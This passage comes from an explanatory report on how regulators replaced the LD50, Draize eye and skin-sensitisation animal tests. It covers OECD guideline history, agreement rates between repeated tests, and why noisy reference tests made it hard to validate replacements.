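According to the Canadian Council on Animal Care's *Acute Mammalian Oral Toxicity*, the number of animals per test fell from 25 to between 5 and 9. Other accounts give 20, 30 or 45 animals for the old test, partly because the OECD changed the minimum in 1987.

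Before the OECD would accept the new tests, their developers had to show that the tests classified chemicals much as the LD50 test did. Toxicologists call an established test used in this way the reference test. Several comparisons, including an international study published in 1990, found that the fixed dose procedure classified chemicals similarly to the LD50 test. The developers of the acute toxic class method also reported good agreement and said their method used 70% fewer animals on average.

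Statistical models showed that all three new tests do badly on substances with slopes as shallow as B's in the earlier example, or shallower, because testing one or two animals then reveals little about how others would respond. In these cases the fixed dose procedure tends to classify a chemical as more dangerous than its LD50 would justify, with a negligible risk of the opposite error. The acute toxic class method can err in either direction, but if the slope is at least 1, its chance of putting a chemical in too lenient a class is at most about 26%. The up-and-down procedure is slow when a chemical takes days to kill, because the laboratory has to wait for each animal's result.

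These comparisons treated the LD50 result as correct, even though two LD50 tests of the same chemical often disagreed. They could show that a new test classified chemicals similarly at lower cost, but not that either test predicted human poisoning well.

### Why the old test outlasted its first replacement

Guideline 401 remained in force for ten years after the OECD adopted the fixed dose procedure. Mutual acceptance of data helps to explain why. Suppose a company wants to sell a chemical in ten countries. Nine accept the fixed dose procedure, but the tenth insists on a single LD50 with a margin of error. If the company runs Guideline 401 on 20 rats, all ten countries have to accept the result. If it runs the fixed dose procedure on 7 rats, it still has to run Guideline 401 for the tenth country, for a total of 27 rats. So even a company that wants to spare animals uses fewer of them by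 running only the old test.

Exporters everywhere would therefore run the old test as long as one important market required it, and no regulator had to persuade the others that it was necessary. In 1985 a member of Parliament described Japan's demand for LD50 tests on certain goods as a trade barrier, and the British trade minister replied that the government wanted Japan's trade barriers removed (Hansard, 1985). By 1989 British officials were lobbying the European Community, the OECD and the United Nations about LD50 requirements, and the Department of Health was coordinating an international study of an alternative that produced no precise LD50 (Hansard, 1989).

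This differs from the lock-in of BLEU, where authors reported the old score because readers wanted to compare it with earlier results. A company testing a weedkiller cares about whether regulators will let it sell the product much more than whether its LD50 is comparable with a competitor's.

Guideline 401 was locked in from 1992 for the many users who needed only a hazard class, based on the three questions set out earlier. Its faults were well known, an approved alternative existed, and its results still determined how companies had to label their products. The case for lock-in is weaker for regulators who needed a single estimate of the LD50. The OECD gave them no approved alternative until it adopted the up-and-down procedure in 1998, and it had to revise that procedure before it met their needs.

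Companies also had little money to gain by pressing for change. Most of the benefit went to the animals and to people who objected to the test, and neither group chose which test to run. Margolis and Liebowitz describe an entrepreneur who profits by moving everyone to a better standard, but such an entrepreneur would have struggled to find companies willing to pay for the switch.

### How the OECD deleted it

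Governments had to act together to remove the test, and it took them about four years. Experts met in Rome in 1998 and in Arlington, Virginia, in 1999 to work out what information each country's regulators needed and whether the three new tests could provide it. Countries were also asked, in a questionnaire, to justify their requirements.

In June 1999 the OECD's chemicals committees concluded that the new tests could not meet every need, but noted that Guideline 401 couldn't always do so either. They agreed in principle to delete the guideline once experts had revised the new tests. The revised tests had to work with animals of one sex and cover doses from 5 to 5,000 mg/kg. Where possible, they also had to provide margins of error and the slope of the dose-response curve.

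Britain was meanwhile restricting the old test. A law amended in September 1998 barred the government from licensing an animal test if a valid, practicable and accepted alternative existed. In October 1999 ministers accepted legal advice that this ruled out using the LD50 test to meet international requirements (Hansard, 1999). They withdrew permission for the test under a newer licence and began reviewing about 50 older ones, though they allowed for cases with no exact alternative. By April 2000 they had removed the test from 12 of the 14 licences issued since 1995, and the holders of the other two were contesting the change (Hansard, 2000).

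Britain could not change what foreign regulators demanded, so its laboratories were like Farrell and Saloner's early adopters, and presumably risked losing work to laboratories abroad. The government therefore pressed the European Commission to interpret the European directive on animal experiments as Britain did. In November 1999 a minister told Parliament that the Commission had formally urged the OECD to withdraw Guideline 401 (Hansard, 1999).

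The OECD's own work fell behind schedule in early 2000 because of questions about mixtures and possible legal problems. Experts meeting in Paris that August fully agreed on all three replacements. In November the member countries agreed to delete Guideline 401 after a year's notice, which OECD (2000) announced as an agreement to abolish unnecessary animal testing. The OECD adopted the revised replacements on 17 December 2001, and the deletion took effect on 17 December 2002.

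The deletion took Guideline 401 off the list of tests covered by mutual acceptance of data, but did not outlaw it. A study begun before the deadline was still valid, even if the company submitted it years later. Regulators in other countries no longer had to accept a study begun after the deadline, and the company might have to pay for one of the replacement tests as well.

The fixed date also meant that no company or regulator had to switch first. They all knew when the others would switch, and they had a year to learn the new methods. The OECD told non-member countries about the date too, because many of their laboratories and regulators used its guidelines.

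In the United States, ICCVAM, the government committee that reviews alternatives to animal tests, had an expert panel examine the up-and-down procedure in 2000 and 2001. In March 2003, three months after the OECD's deadline, the committee sent federal agencies its recommendation to use the procedure instead of the conventional LD50 test.

### The unit survives

Regulators still define hazard classes by lethal dose. While the OECD was replacing Guideline 401, governments were also agreeing on common classes for the whole world, the Globally Harmonised System. It has five categories for substances that people might swallow:

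| Category | LD50 in mg/kg | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 5 | Fatal if swallowed |
| 2 | Over 5, up to 50 | Fatal if swallowed |
| 3 | Over 50, up to 300 | Toxic if swallowed |
| 4 | Over 300, up to 2,000 | Harmful if swallowed |
| 5 | Over 2,000, up to 5,000 | May be harmful if swallowed |

The revised fixed dose and acute toxic class methods use doses of 5, 50, 300 and 2,000 mg/kg because these are the boundaries between the toxicity categories. So although a laboratory running the fixed dose procedure looks for illness instead of death, it still converts its results into a range of lethal doses.

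Carstensen and colleagues had wanted regulators to eventually classify chemicals by a score based on symptoms and their severity instead of by LD50, as they already did for skin and eye irritation. They recognized that the new scores would have to match the existing LD50 classes closely enough not to conflict with them. The OECD never made that change. Keeping the LD50 as the unit probably made it easier to delete the test, because no country had to rewrite its labels or reclassify chemicals it had already assessed.

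Old results remained in use as well. Under the European Union's chemicals law, REACH, companies must submit safety data for the substances they sell. *Analysis of Public Oral Toxicity Data from REACH Registrations 2008–2014* (Luechtefeld, Maertens and colleagues, 2016) examined 13,832 oral toxicity studies from these files. Twelve years after the OECD deleted Guideline 401, 75% of the studies came from that test, 11% from each of the fixed dose and acute toxic class methods, and 1.5% from the up-and-down procedure. These figures don't show that laboratories were still running the old test, because the OECD had deliberately allowed companies to reuse old results, which requires no more animals.

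About 76% of the substances needed no warning about swallowing, and only 0.6% were in the "fatal" group. For the majority, a regulator mainly needs to know that the LD50 is above 2,000 mg/kg, which a laboratory can often establish with five or six animals in a single high-dose test.

The US Environmental Protection Agency's rule for industrial chemicals, *TSCA acute oral toxicity*, still defines the LD50 but allows the three OECD replacements in place of the "traditional" test. The OECD's up-and-down guideline, *Acute Oral Toxicity* (2022), still describes a method for estimating an LD50. Researchers in New South Wales, Australia, must apply for permission to run LD50 tests. On the state's form, NSW DPI's *Animal Research Form P LD50 Concurrence Application* (2025), they state whether they need the test to export a product and, if so, which countries require it, so foreign requirements can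 evidently still be a reason for running one.

Lethal tests continue outside the part of the law that the OECD changed. *Help us gain a ban on the LD50*, by the campaign group Animal Aid, cites official figures showing that researchers in Great Britain carried out 11,519 procedures in 2023 to find lethal doses or lethal concentrations, only 10 of them for laws on industrial chemicals. The total includes inhalation tests, which measure the concentration in air that kills half the animals. *A statistical evaluation of the effects of gender differences* notes that the OECD's guideline for these tests, number 403, had much the same design as Guideline 401 and stayed in force after 401 was withdrawn.

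### Predicting the LD50 by computer

Toxicologists can now use computer models to estimate a chemical's LD50 from its structure, without testing more animals. One of the best known is CATMoS (the Collaborative Acute Toxicity Modeling Suite), which combines predictions from models that many research groups built with existing rat data. Cell tests have a smaller role. ICCVAM has endorsed two, but only for choosing the first dose in an animal test.

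The models are judged against the same reference test as the three animal replacements, so variation in rat results limits how well they can appear to perform. If a second rat study matches the first one's hazard class only 60% of the time, rejecting a model for matching it 65% of the time would be unreasonable. Karmaus and colleagues compiled their data partly to give developers and regulators this baseline.

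The baseline rate of agreement between repeated tests depends on how the results are classified. Luechtefeld and colleagues asked only whether a chemical's LD50 was above or below 2,000 mg/kg. Repeated tests under the same guideline agreed more than 90% of the time, and tests under different guidelines agreed at least 75% of the time. Two classes leave less room for disagreement than five or six, and many chemicals have an LD50 far from 2,000 mg/kg.

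They also trained a small neural network to answer the question from a chemical's structure and its similarity to other chemicals. It correctly classified 71% of the 268 chemicals with an LD50 below 2,000 and 72% of the 791 above. At those rates, it would miss 78 of the more toxic chemicals and wrongly flag about 220 of the others, which is not good enough to replace a test. They built it from only 1,059 chemicals, though, and later models have had far more data.

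Sometimes a regulator can do without both the model and the test. Companies that make larger amounts of a chemical must also give it to rats every day for 28 days and find the highest dose that does no harm. Luechtefeld and colleagues found that when this dose was above 200 mg/kg a day, the LD50 was above 2,000 mg/kg in about 90% of cases. Using that threshold to rule out acute toxicity would have avoided 928 of the earlier acute studies. But laboratories often use an acute study to choose the doses for the 28-day study, so they would first need another way to choose them.

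## The Draize eye test

The Draize eye test measures how badly a substance irritates or damages rabbits' eyes. Regulators have used it since the 1960s to decide which products need a warning about eye damage. Toxicologists knew by 1971 that laboratories often got different results for the same substance, but no complete replacement was approved until 2022. One reason is that every candidate had to match the rabbit results, which were themselves inconsistent.

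### From an eye to a number

John Draize, Geoffrey Woodard and Herbert Calvery of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published the method in 1944. A technician puts 0.1 millilitres of a liquid, or up to 0.1 grams of a powder, inside the lower eyelid of an albino rabbit. The other eye stays untreated for comparison. An observer grades the treated eye after 1, 24, 48 and 72 hours, and then at intervals for up to three weeks if it has not healed.

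The grades cover the cornea (the clear front of the eye), the iris and the conjunctiva (the membrane that lines the eyelids). A formula combines them into a score from 0 to 110:

| Part of the eye | What the observer grades | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornea | Cloudiness (0–4), area affected (0–4) | Cloudiness × area × 5 | 80 |
| Iris | Inflammation (0–2) | Grade × 5 | 10 |
| Conjunctiva | Redness (0–3), swelling (0–4), discharge (0–3) | Sum × 2 | 20 |

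The cornea accounts for almost three quarters of the scale because lasting cloudiness there can blind an animal or a person. A rabbit with grade 2 cloudiness over a grade 3 area, an iris grade of 1, and conjunctiva grades of 2, 2 and 1 scores 30 + 5 + 10 = 45. If the observer had judged the details of the iris "clearly visible" rather than "slightly obscured", the cloudiness would have been grade 1 and the score 30.

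Researchers use this score to compare tests, but regulators classify chemicals by the separate grades and by whether the eye recovers. Under the Globally Harmonised System, Category 1 means serious damage, which includes any effect that lasts beyond 21 days, even in one rabbit. Category 2 means irritation that heals. Some countries divide it into 2A and 2B, with 2B for milder irritation that heals within a week. Chemicals in neither category need no eye warning.

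### How it entered the rules

The FDA adopted the test in 1961 for foods, drugs and cosmetics. According to *The Isolated Chicken Eye test to replace the Draize test in rabbits* (Prinsen, Hendriksen and colleagues, 2017), people already saw the subjective grading as a considerable problem, and the agency issued an illustrated guide for observers in 1964. The OECD made the test Guideline 405 in 1981, bringing it under the same mutual acceptance of data as the LD50 test, and the European Community followed in 1984.

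US rules called for six rabbits, while the OECD recommended three. The first version of the OECD guideline warned that results in rabbits were only a limited guide to effects in people, and that albino rabbits were usually more sensitive than people.

### How often a second test agrees

Weil and Scala (1971), in *Study of intra- and interlaboratory variability*, compared results from about two dozen laboratories that had tested the same substances on rabbits' eyes and skin. The results differed so much that Weil and Scala advised against putting the procedures into any new regulations.

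The Danish EPA's *Alternatives to animal experiments for eye irritation* cites their work for a variation of 40–60% in the eye test (the standard deviation divided by the average), and gives 10–26% for six tests that don't use live animals. The comparison is biased toward the newer tests because each of their figures comes from repeated tests of one familiar substance.

Defenders of the rabbit test could say that laboratories in 1971 had no common guideline. Luechtefeld, Maertens and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of Draize Eye Irritation Testing and its Prediction*, had more recent evidence from companies' REACH safety files. For 491 substances with at least two rabbit studies, they calculated how likely each result was to follow another:

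| One study's result | Other study: Category 1 | Category 2A | Category 2B | No warning needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | 73% | 16.1% | 0.4% | 10.4% |
| Category 2A | 4.2% | 32.9% | 3.5% | 59.4% |
| Category 2B | 0.2% | 4% | 15.5% | 80.2% |
| No warning needed | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.5% | 93.9% |

The test was fairly consistent for harmless chemicals and for the most damaging ones, but very inconsistent for those in between. When one study rated a chemical 2A or 2B, the most likely result of another study was that the chemical needed no warning. This is partly because most chemicals are harmless to eyes, so even a low false-positive rate produces many of the mild positive results.

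These figures are rough, partly because the software could identify a clear category for only 491 of the 1,279 substances with repeat studies. The files also listed exactly 45 studies for each of 69 substances, which suggests that companies had attached the same set of studies to a whole family of chemicals.

Smaller and cleaner datasets also show the test's weakness in the middle of the irritation scale. OECD's *Supporting Document for Evaluation and Review of Test Guideline 467* (2022) examined 24 liquids that different laboratories had tested independently. For 14 of them, both studies found that no warning was needed. But three of the four liquids whose highest result was Category 2 could equally have been classified as needing no warning.

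Adriaens, Barroso and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective analysis of the Draize test for serious eye damage/eye irritation*, found much less disagreement. They drew random groups of three rabbits from past studies of chemicals in the same category and classified each group as if it were a new test. At least 11% of Category 1 chemicals could equally have been classified as Category 2, and about 12% of Category 2 chemicals as needing no warning. These figures are probably lower limits on the disagreement, because the method captures differences between rabbits but not between the laboratories that grade them.

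### The limit set by a noisy reference test

The rabbit test's own errors limit how often an accurate new test can agree with it. Suppose the rabbit test correctly predicts whether a chemical irritates human eyes for 80 out of 100 chemicals, and a new test is right about all 100. The two tests will disagree on 20 chemicals, and a reviewer who treats the rabbit results as the truth will wrongly record those disagreements as errors by the new test.

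If there are only two classes and the rabbit test's errors are random, the same reasoning gives the agreement for other new tests:

| New test | Right about people | Agrees with the first rabbit test |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect test | 100% | 80% |
| Good test whose errors are unrelated to the rabbits' | 90% | 74% |
| Second rabbit test | 80% | 68% |
| Test that repeats every error of the first rabbit test | 80% | 100% |

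The second row, for example, is 0.9 × 0.8 for the cases where both tests are right, plus 0.1 × 0.2 for the cases where both are wrong. If the reviewer requires 85% agreement, the perfect test fails and only the test that reproduces the rabbit test's errors passes. The rabbit test would also fail if it were submitted as a new test.

Testing each chemical on more rabbits would raise the limit. If five laboratories each tested every chemical and the reviewer took the majority result, the reference would be right 94% of the time. But this would take five times as many animals, and the method being validated is meant to spare animals. A European pilot study published in 1991 used old results from the literature because its organisers ruled out new rabbit tests on ethical grounds.

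The limit is even lower for mild products. *Eye Irritation Testing* (Balls, Berg and colleagues, 1999) describes a computer simulation of a new test with no variation of its own. Variation in the rabbit scores alone limited the test's correlation with them to 0.89–0.95 when the chemicals covered scores from 0 to 100, and to 0.65–0.80 when they covered scores from 0 to 40, which are typical of cosmetic ingredients. The same amount of noise lowers the correlation more when the true differences are small. Similarly, BLEU ranked very different translation systems well but was less reliable for similar ones.

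Some of the rabbit test's errors are systematic. Rabbits have a third eyelid that can wipe a substance off the eye, and people don't. Powders can also stay trapped under a rabbit's eyelid for up to 24 hours, unlike in a human accident. Sodium perborate, a bleaching agent, counted as a severe irritant despite scoring only 30 out of 110, because two rabbits had very cloudy corneas three weeks later. Several laboratory tests had rated it as mild, which was wrong by the rabbit test's classification.

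These differences influenced the design of the replacements. When Menk Prinsen's group looked for slaughterhouse eyes to use in place of live rabbits, it expected pigs' eyes to be the most suitable because those resemble human eyes. The group chose chickens' eyes instead, mainly because the results had to match the rabbit's. A chicken's cornea is about 0.4 mm thick, like a rabbit's, while a human's is about 0.53 mm and a pig's 0.6 to 0.7 mm. Pigs' eyes were also harder to collect and almost too thick for the group's measuring device.

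Toxicologists could avoid the limit by using human results as the standard, as they later did for skin allergy tests, but nobody can put a possibly blinding chemical in a volunteer's eye.

### Why nothing passed in the 1990s

By 1999, according to Balls and colleagues, scientists had probably put more effort into replacing the Draize eye test than into replacing all other short-term animal toxicity tests combined. In one of the largest studies, the European Commission and the British Home Office had 37 laboratories run nine candidate tests on 60 coded chemicals. Some tests used cells in a dish, and others used fertilised hens' eggs or eyes from dead animals.

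Laboratories running the same test got similar results, but these results predicted the rabbit scores poorly. Correlations were typically below 0.6, and the margin of error on a predicted score was often more than ±40 points. Noise in the rabbit data can't fully explain this, because even with that noise, a perfect test would have reached a correlation of about 0.9 on chemicals across the full scale.

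COLIPA, the European cosmetics trade association, ran the next large study, with ten tests, 55 ingredients and products, and 32 laboratories. This time the tests' developers had to set their formulas for predicting rabbit scores before the study began, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results. Again, no test qualified across the whole range of irritancy.

The most successful test was Skin2, which used a small piece of tissue grown from human skin cells. Its predictions correlated with the rabbit scores at 0.91 and 0.85 in the two laboratories that tested all 55 substances. For finished products alone, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.73, which may be close to the best any test could have achieved with mild products.

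The Danish EPA complained that participants learned only afterwards that the organisers would not assess a test's reproducibility unless four laboratories had run it. The agency was not a neutral critic, because it had funded one of the two Skin2 laboratories. There were also real doubts about Skin2's consistency. A Procter & Gamble laboratory found 20 of the substances less irritating than the other two laboratories did, perhaps because its tissue had spent a different time in transit. The manufacturer stopped selling Skin2 shortly after the study, before anyone could settle the matter.

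A German study tested 200 chemicals with two methods but discarded 57 because the laboratory or rabbit data were not good enough. During the project, the EU changed its definition of a severe irritant to include any damage that remained after 21 days, and the formulas fitted to the old definition no longer worked well. A new formula that combined both methods still missed 29% of severe irritants and wrongly flagged 22% of other chemicals, the Danish EPA reports.

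The new definition depended partly on whether eye damage lasted, which these methods could not observe. A test on cells that takes minutes or hours can't show whether an eye will heal in three weeks. Adriaens and colleagues found that between 36% and 65% of Category 1 chemicals, depending on the database, were in that category only because the damage lasted. Many of the cell tests also worked only with substances that dissolve in water.

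### Campaigns and company money

Cosmetics companies paid for much of this research after campaigners made the rabbit test bad for business. On 15 April 1980 the animal rights campaigner Henry Spira bought a full page in the *New York Times* to accuse Revlon of blinding rabbits for the sake of beauty. According to Prinsen and colleagues, Revlon had given $750,000 to a fund for alternatives within a year, and Avon, Estée Lauder, Chanel and others followed. The money led to the creation of the Center for Alternatives to Animal Testing at Johns Hopkins University in 1981.

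Companies had little to gain by opposing the LD50 test, but Spira gave cosmetics firms a commercial reason to want a replacement for the Draize test. A shopper who disliked the test could buy another brand of lipstick. Makers of pesticides and industrial chemicals faced much less of this pressure.

The donations helped scientists develop new methods but could not make regulators accept them. In the European files that Luechtefeld and colleagues examined, the number of rabbit eye tests peaked around 1985 and then fell for a decade. The campaign may have contributed to this decline, but the timing doesn't prove that it did.

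Campaigners had more direct success through legislation. The EU banned animal tests of cosmetic ingredients from 2009, even though no approved method could fully replace the rabbit test at the time.

### Replacing the test in parts

Elsewhere, regulators first accepted new methods for the mildest and most severe ends of the scale, where the rabbit test was most consistent. In 2009 the OECD adopted two tests that use tissue from slaughterhouses, one on cows' corneas and one on chickens' eyes, but only for identifying chemicals that cause serious damage. In the cow test, the laboratory measures how much light the cornea blocks after exposure and how much dye leaks through it. A company could skip the rabbit test if the result was severe, but otherwise it still needed another test.

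In 2013 the OECD extended both methods to chemicals that need no warning. It later accepted tests on reconstructed human tissue for the same purpose. A laboratory puts the chemical on a thin layer of human cells grown to resemble the surface of the cornea, then uses a dye to measure how many cells survive.

Experts had proposed in 2005 that laboratories combine such methods. Laboratories would start with a test for severe damage if they expected a chemical to be dangerous, or a test for harmlessness if they expected it to be safe. Chemicals that neither test could classify would go in a middle category. The rabbit results were least reliable in that category, so it was hard to show that the combination worked.

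The OECD approved a complete method in 2022 as Guideline 467. It fixes the tests and the rules for interpreting them, so nobody has to make a judgement at the end. One of its two original procedures, for liquids other than surfactants (detergent-like substances), goes as follows:

1. If the liquid barely dissolves in water (less than 0.02 mg per millilitre), or has a certain combination of oiliness, volatility and low surface tension, it needs no warning.
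2. Otherwise, the laboratory tests it on reconstructed human tissue. If enough cells survive, it needs no warning.
3. If too few survive, the laboratory tests it on a cow's cornea. If the cornea becomes cloudy enough, the liquid is in Category 1.
4. Any remaining liquid is in Category 2.

The developers added the first step because the tissue test had flagged some liquids of this kind that rabbits tolerated. Those results may have been false positives. But Prinsen and colleagues had noted that water-repellent substances mix poorly with tears and that a rabbit's third eyelid quickly removes them, so the rule may partly reproduce a peculiarity of rabbits.

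The OECD also set realistic pass marks. A combined method had to match the rabbit result for at least 75% of Category 1 chemicals, 50% of Category 2 chemicals and 70% of those that need no warning. The 50% mark was reasonable because, in Luechtefeld's data, a second rabbit study confirmed a Category 2 result less than 40% of the time. The trade association Cosmetics Europe, formerly COLIPA, had both developed the procedures and proposed target values. An OECD expert group agreed on the final values.

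Reviewers also left out chemicals whose repeated rabbit tests disagreed. Ethanol, for example, was Category 1 in one study and Category 2 in two others. Excluding such chemicals gave the new methods a more consistent reference, but their record provides little evidence of how well they work on the chemicals that are hardest to classify.

ICAPO (2024), a coalition of animal protection groups, reported that the OECD extended Guideline 467 to solids in 2024. The OECD extended it to surfactants in 2025. Another 2022 guideline, 492B, covers all three classes using only reconstructed tissue.

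### The rabbit test in 2026

The OECD deleted its LD50 guideline but kept Guideline 405, which covers the Draize test. The 2021 version, *In Vivo Eye Irritation/Serious Eye Damage*, allows laboratories to use rabbits only as a last resort, after reviewing existing data and running non-animal tests. They should start with one rabbit and stop if its eye suffers serious damage. Otherwise they confirm the result in up to two more. They should routinely give painkillers and a local anaesthetic, and they normally observe unhealed eyes for up to 21 days. The guideline still describes the grading as "necessarily subjective".

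The guideline allows the rabbit test when a chemical doesn't suit the other methods or when their results are inconclusive. It also acknowledges that some authorities may still require the test. Pesticides are the clearest case. *Human relevance of in vivo and in vitro skin irritation tests* (2024) describes six short-term animal studies, known informally as the "six-pack", that pesticide products have to undergo, including one for eye irritation.

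US rules for hazardous consumer products also retained the test. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's version (2014) specifies six albino rabbits, twice the OECD's maximum, though it recommends pain relief. In Europe, REACH once recommended the rabbit test for substances made or imported in amounts above ten tonnes a year, but since 2016 it has normally required non-animal tests.

The Draize test is hard to call locked in before 2009, despite its known faults, because no alternative had passed validation. A good alternative might have existed, but no one could have proved it was good if its results disagreed with those from rabbits. The case for calling the test locked in is stronger now that approved methods cover liquids, solids and surfactants. Pesticide regulators still have some reason for caution, because pesticide products are usually mixtures, and the liquids used to validate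 the original Guideline 467 procedures were single substances, some dissolved in water.

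## Skin allergy tests

Skin allergy tests predict whether repeated contact with a substance will make people allergic to it, as happens with some perfume ingredients and hair dyes. Toxicologists call this skin sensitisation. They tested for it on guinea pigs and later on mice, and since 2021 the OECD has had a guideline for testing without animals. Unlike those who tried to replace the Draize test, the guideline's developers could compare both the new methods and the mouse test with results from human volunteers. The mouse test missed few allergens but flagged most of the harmless chemicals.

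### From guinea pigs to mice

Most chemicals that cause skin allergies are too small for the immune system to notice on their own. The OECD's *Defined Approaches for Skin Sensitisation* (2021) sets out the steps by which they cause an allergy:

1. The chemical binds to proteins in the skin.
2. Keratinocytes, the cells that make up most of the outer skin, respond with inflammation and switch on protective genes.
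3. Dendritic cells, which alert the rest of the immune system to foreign material, become active.
4. T cells that recognise the altered protein multiply.

After that, further contact can bring on a rash.

The guinea pig tests follow the whole process. In the Guinea Pig Maximisation Test, the laboratory injects a guinea pig with the chemical and an adjuvant, a substance that strengthens the immune response. It later puts the chemical on the skin and looks for a reaction. The Buehler test leaves out the adjuvant. The OECD adopted the guinea pig methods as Guideline 406 in 1981, although nobody had formally validated them.

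The local lymph node assay (LLNA) stops at the fourth step, before the animal gets a rash. The laboratory puts the chemical on the ears of mice and a few days later injects them with radioactive thymidine, a building block of DNA. Dividing cells absorb the thymidine, so the radioactivity in the lymph nodes near the ears shows how fast the cells there are multiplying. The laboratory divides this radioactivity by the level in untreated mice to get the stimulation index. The OECD's *Test No. 429* classifies a chemical as a sensitiser if the index is 3 or more.

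The test also measures potency as the EC3, the concentration that would give an index of 3. If a 5% solution gives an index of 2 and a 10% solution gives 4, the EC3 is about 7.5%. Strong allergens have a low EC3. The Globally Harmonised System puts chemicals with an EC3 of 2% or less in Category 1A and other sensitisers in Category 1B.

In 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) named the LLNA its preferred test. The EPA considers it more quantitative, less subjective and better for the animals than the guinea pig tests. Canada's animal care council, the CCAC, still lists the LLNA as the "alternative" to the guinea pig tests, although it is now the test that newer alternatives have to replace.

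### Two out of three

By 2018 the OECD had guidelines for laboratory tests of each of the first three steps, but no single test was good enough to replace an animal test. Guideline 497, adopted in June 2021, combines these tests. According to the National Toxicology Program's *Defined Approaches to Identify Potential Skin Sensitizers*, it was the first internationally harmonised guideline for identifying skin sensitisers without animals.

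The guideline consists of "defined approaches", which are fixed combinations of tests and rules like those the OECD adopted for eye damage a year later. In the simplest, "2 out of 3", the laboratory runs tests for two of the steps. If the results agree, it accepts them. If they disagree, it runs the third test and takes the majority result.

The original version uses these tests:

- **DPRA** measures how much of two short protein fragments, called peptides, the chemical uses up by binding to them.
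- **KeratinoSens** uses human skin cells that glow when the chemical switches on a protective gene.
- **h-CLAT** uses human immune cells and measures two proteins, CD86 and CD54, that become more common on the cells' surface when they are active.

Each test has a cut-off and a borderline range around it, because a repeat test could easily move a result near the cut-off to the other side. Here is how an invented chemical might do:

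| Test | Positive above | Borderline range | Invented result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPRA | 6.38% of peptide used up | 4.95–8.32% | 15% | Positive |
| KeratinoSens | 1.5 times normal gene activity | 1.35–1.67 times | 1.2 times | Negative |
| h-CLAT, CD86 | 150% of normal | 122–184% | 210% | Positive |
| h-CLAT, CD54 | 200% of normal | 157–255% | 130% | Negative |

The first two tests disagree, so the laboratory runs h-CLAT. One raised protein is enough for a positive result, so two of the three tests are positive and the chemical is a sensitiser. If CD86 had been at 170%, h-CLAT would have been borderline and the overall result inconclusive. However, the guideline lets regulators count a borderline positive as positive in some circumstances. In practice, laboratories repeat the cell tests, and the guideline has further rules for combining the runs.

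A majority vote works best when the tests make different mistakes. If each test were right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, at least two of the three would be right about 90% of the time. But the real tests share some weaknesses. Some chemicals become allergens only after air or skin enzymes change them, and cells in a dish have few of those enzymes.

The OECD's *Supporting document to Test Guideline 497 on Defined Approaches for Skin Sensitisation* (2026) lists 29 chemicals of this kind, all positive in the mouse test. Where the tests gave clear results, DPRA missed 7 of 26, KeratinoSens missed 9 of 27, and h-CLAT missed only 1 of 23. The combination of all three missed 4 of 23. It did worse on these chemicals than h-CLAT alone because negative results from the other two tests could override a positive h-CLAT result.

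### The comparison with people

Companies had been testing substances, many of them perfume ingredients, on volunteers for decades. In a predictive patch test, people wear patches containing the substance several times, then wear one again after a break to see whether they react. A preliminary comparison published in 2018 suggested that many of the new combinations predicted human reactions better than the LLNA did. The OECD's expert group decided that it needed to check the human data as carefully as the mouse data before relying on this comparison.

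A subgroup collected 2,277 patch test results from as far back as the late 1950s. About 73% of the sufficiently reliable results could not show whether a chemical was a sensitiser, mainly because the testers had normally tried only one dose, which was often too high or too low. Of the 196 chemicals on the guideline's reference list, 104 had usable human data, and the subgroup could classify 66 of them, 55 as sensitisers and 11 as non-sensitisers.

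The OECD then compared the mouse test and "2 out of 3" with these classifications:

| | Mouse test (LLNA) | 2 out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals compared | 56 | 55 |
| Sensitisers missed | 3 of 47 (6%) | 5 of 47 (11%) |
| Harmless chemicals flagged | 7 of 9 (78%) | 1 of 8 (13%) |
| Accuracy | 82% | 89% |
| Balanced accuracy | 58% | 88% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on sensitisers and on harmless chemicals. It is more informative here than ordinary accuracy because most of the chemicals were sensitisers. A test that called every chemical a sensitiser would have correctly classified 47 of the 56 in the mouse column (84%), slightly more than the mouse test did, but its balanced accuracy would have been 50%.

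The figures for "2 out of 3" leave out ten chemicals with inconclusive results. If the laboratory ignores the borderline ranges and classifies every chemical, the combination misses 17% of sensitisers and flags 18% of harmless chemicals. It still raises far fewer false alarms than the mouse test, but it misses sensitisers at nearly three times the rate, so a regulator who cared only about protecting consumers could reasonably prefer the mouse test.

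The small number of harmless chemicals makes the false alarm rates very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the share correctly cleared is about 3% to 60% for the mouse test and about 47% to nearly 100% for "2 out of 3". In the OECD's *Annex 9* (2026), a single chemical lowered the combination's balanced accuracy from 87% to 77%. Analysts had replaced KeratinoSens with a newer test, and the combination then wrongly flagged one more of the five harmless chemicals in a set of 21.

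### What the human data changed

Without the human data, toxicologists would have had to use the mouse test (the LLNA) as the reference, as they had used the Draize test. Judged against the LLNA, "2 out of 3" misclassified 23 of 134 chemicals, including 19 sensitisers that it missed. With the human data, toxicologists could measure the LLNA's error rate too, so when the two methods disagreed, the LLNA might be wrong.

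The experts could check this using chemicals that dissolve much better in fat than in water. Chemists measure this by log P. A chemical with a log P of 3.5 is about 3,000 times more concentrated in an oily solvent than in water when the two are in contact. Above that level, the three laboratory tests detected 17–29% fewer of the chemicals that were positive in mice. Denmark suggested that these chemicals dissolved too poorly to reach the cells.

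Further analysis found evidence against that explanation, because most of the chemicals that the cell tests had missed were toxic to the cells and so must have reached them. Human data showed that most of the mouse test's false alarms were for chemicals in this same range. The new tests may therefore have looked worse there partly because the mouse results used to judge them were wrong.

According to an annex by the OECD (2026), the laboratories that validated the LLNA could not have noticed this, because their set of chemicals lacked the comparative data for this range. The annex concludes that if a laboratory test gives a negative result for such a chemical, turning to the LLNA is "not necessarily a better option". In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, adopting the LLNA was at worst a second-degree error, a sensible choice whose faults emerged later. But the evidence is thin, because only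 12 of these chemicals had human classifications, and the OECD drew no firm conclusion about how many sensitisers the combinations miss in this range.

New methods can also reproduce an old test's errors. Two other approaches in Guideline 497 combine DPRA and h-CLAT with software that predicts allergies from a chemical's structure. Its developers had trained the software on animal results, and it agreed with the mouse test on fat-soluble chemicals much better than the laboratory tests did. But when compared with the human data, each approach correctly identified only four of nine harmless chemicals. The software may have learned some of the animal tests' false positives, but h-CLAT may also have contributed, since on its own it flagged almost half of the harmless chemicals.

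### How strong an allergen?

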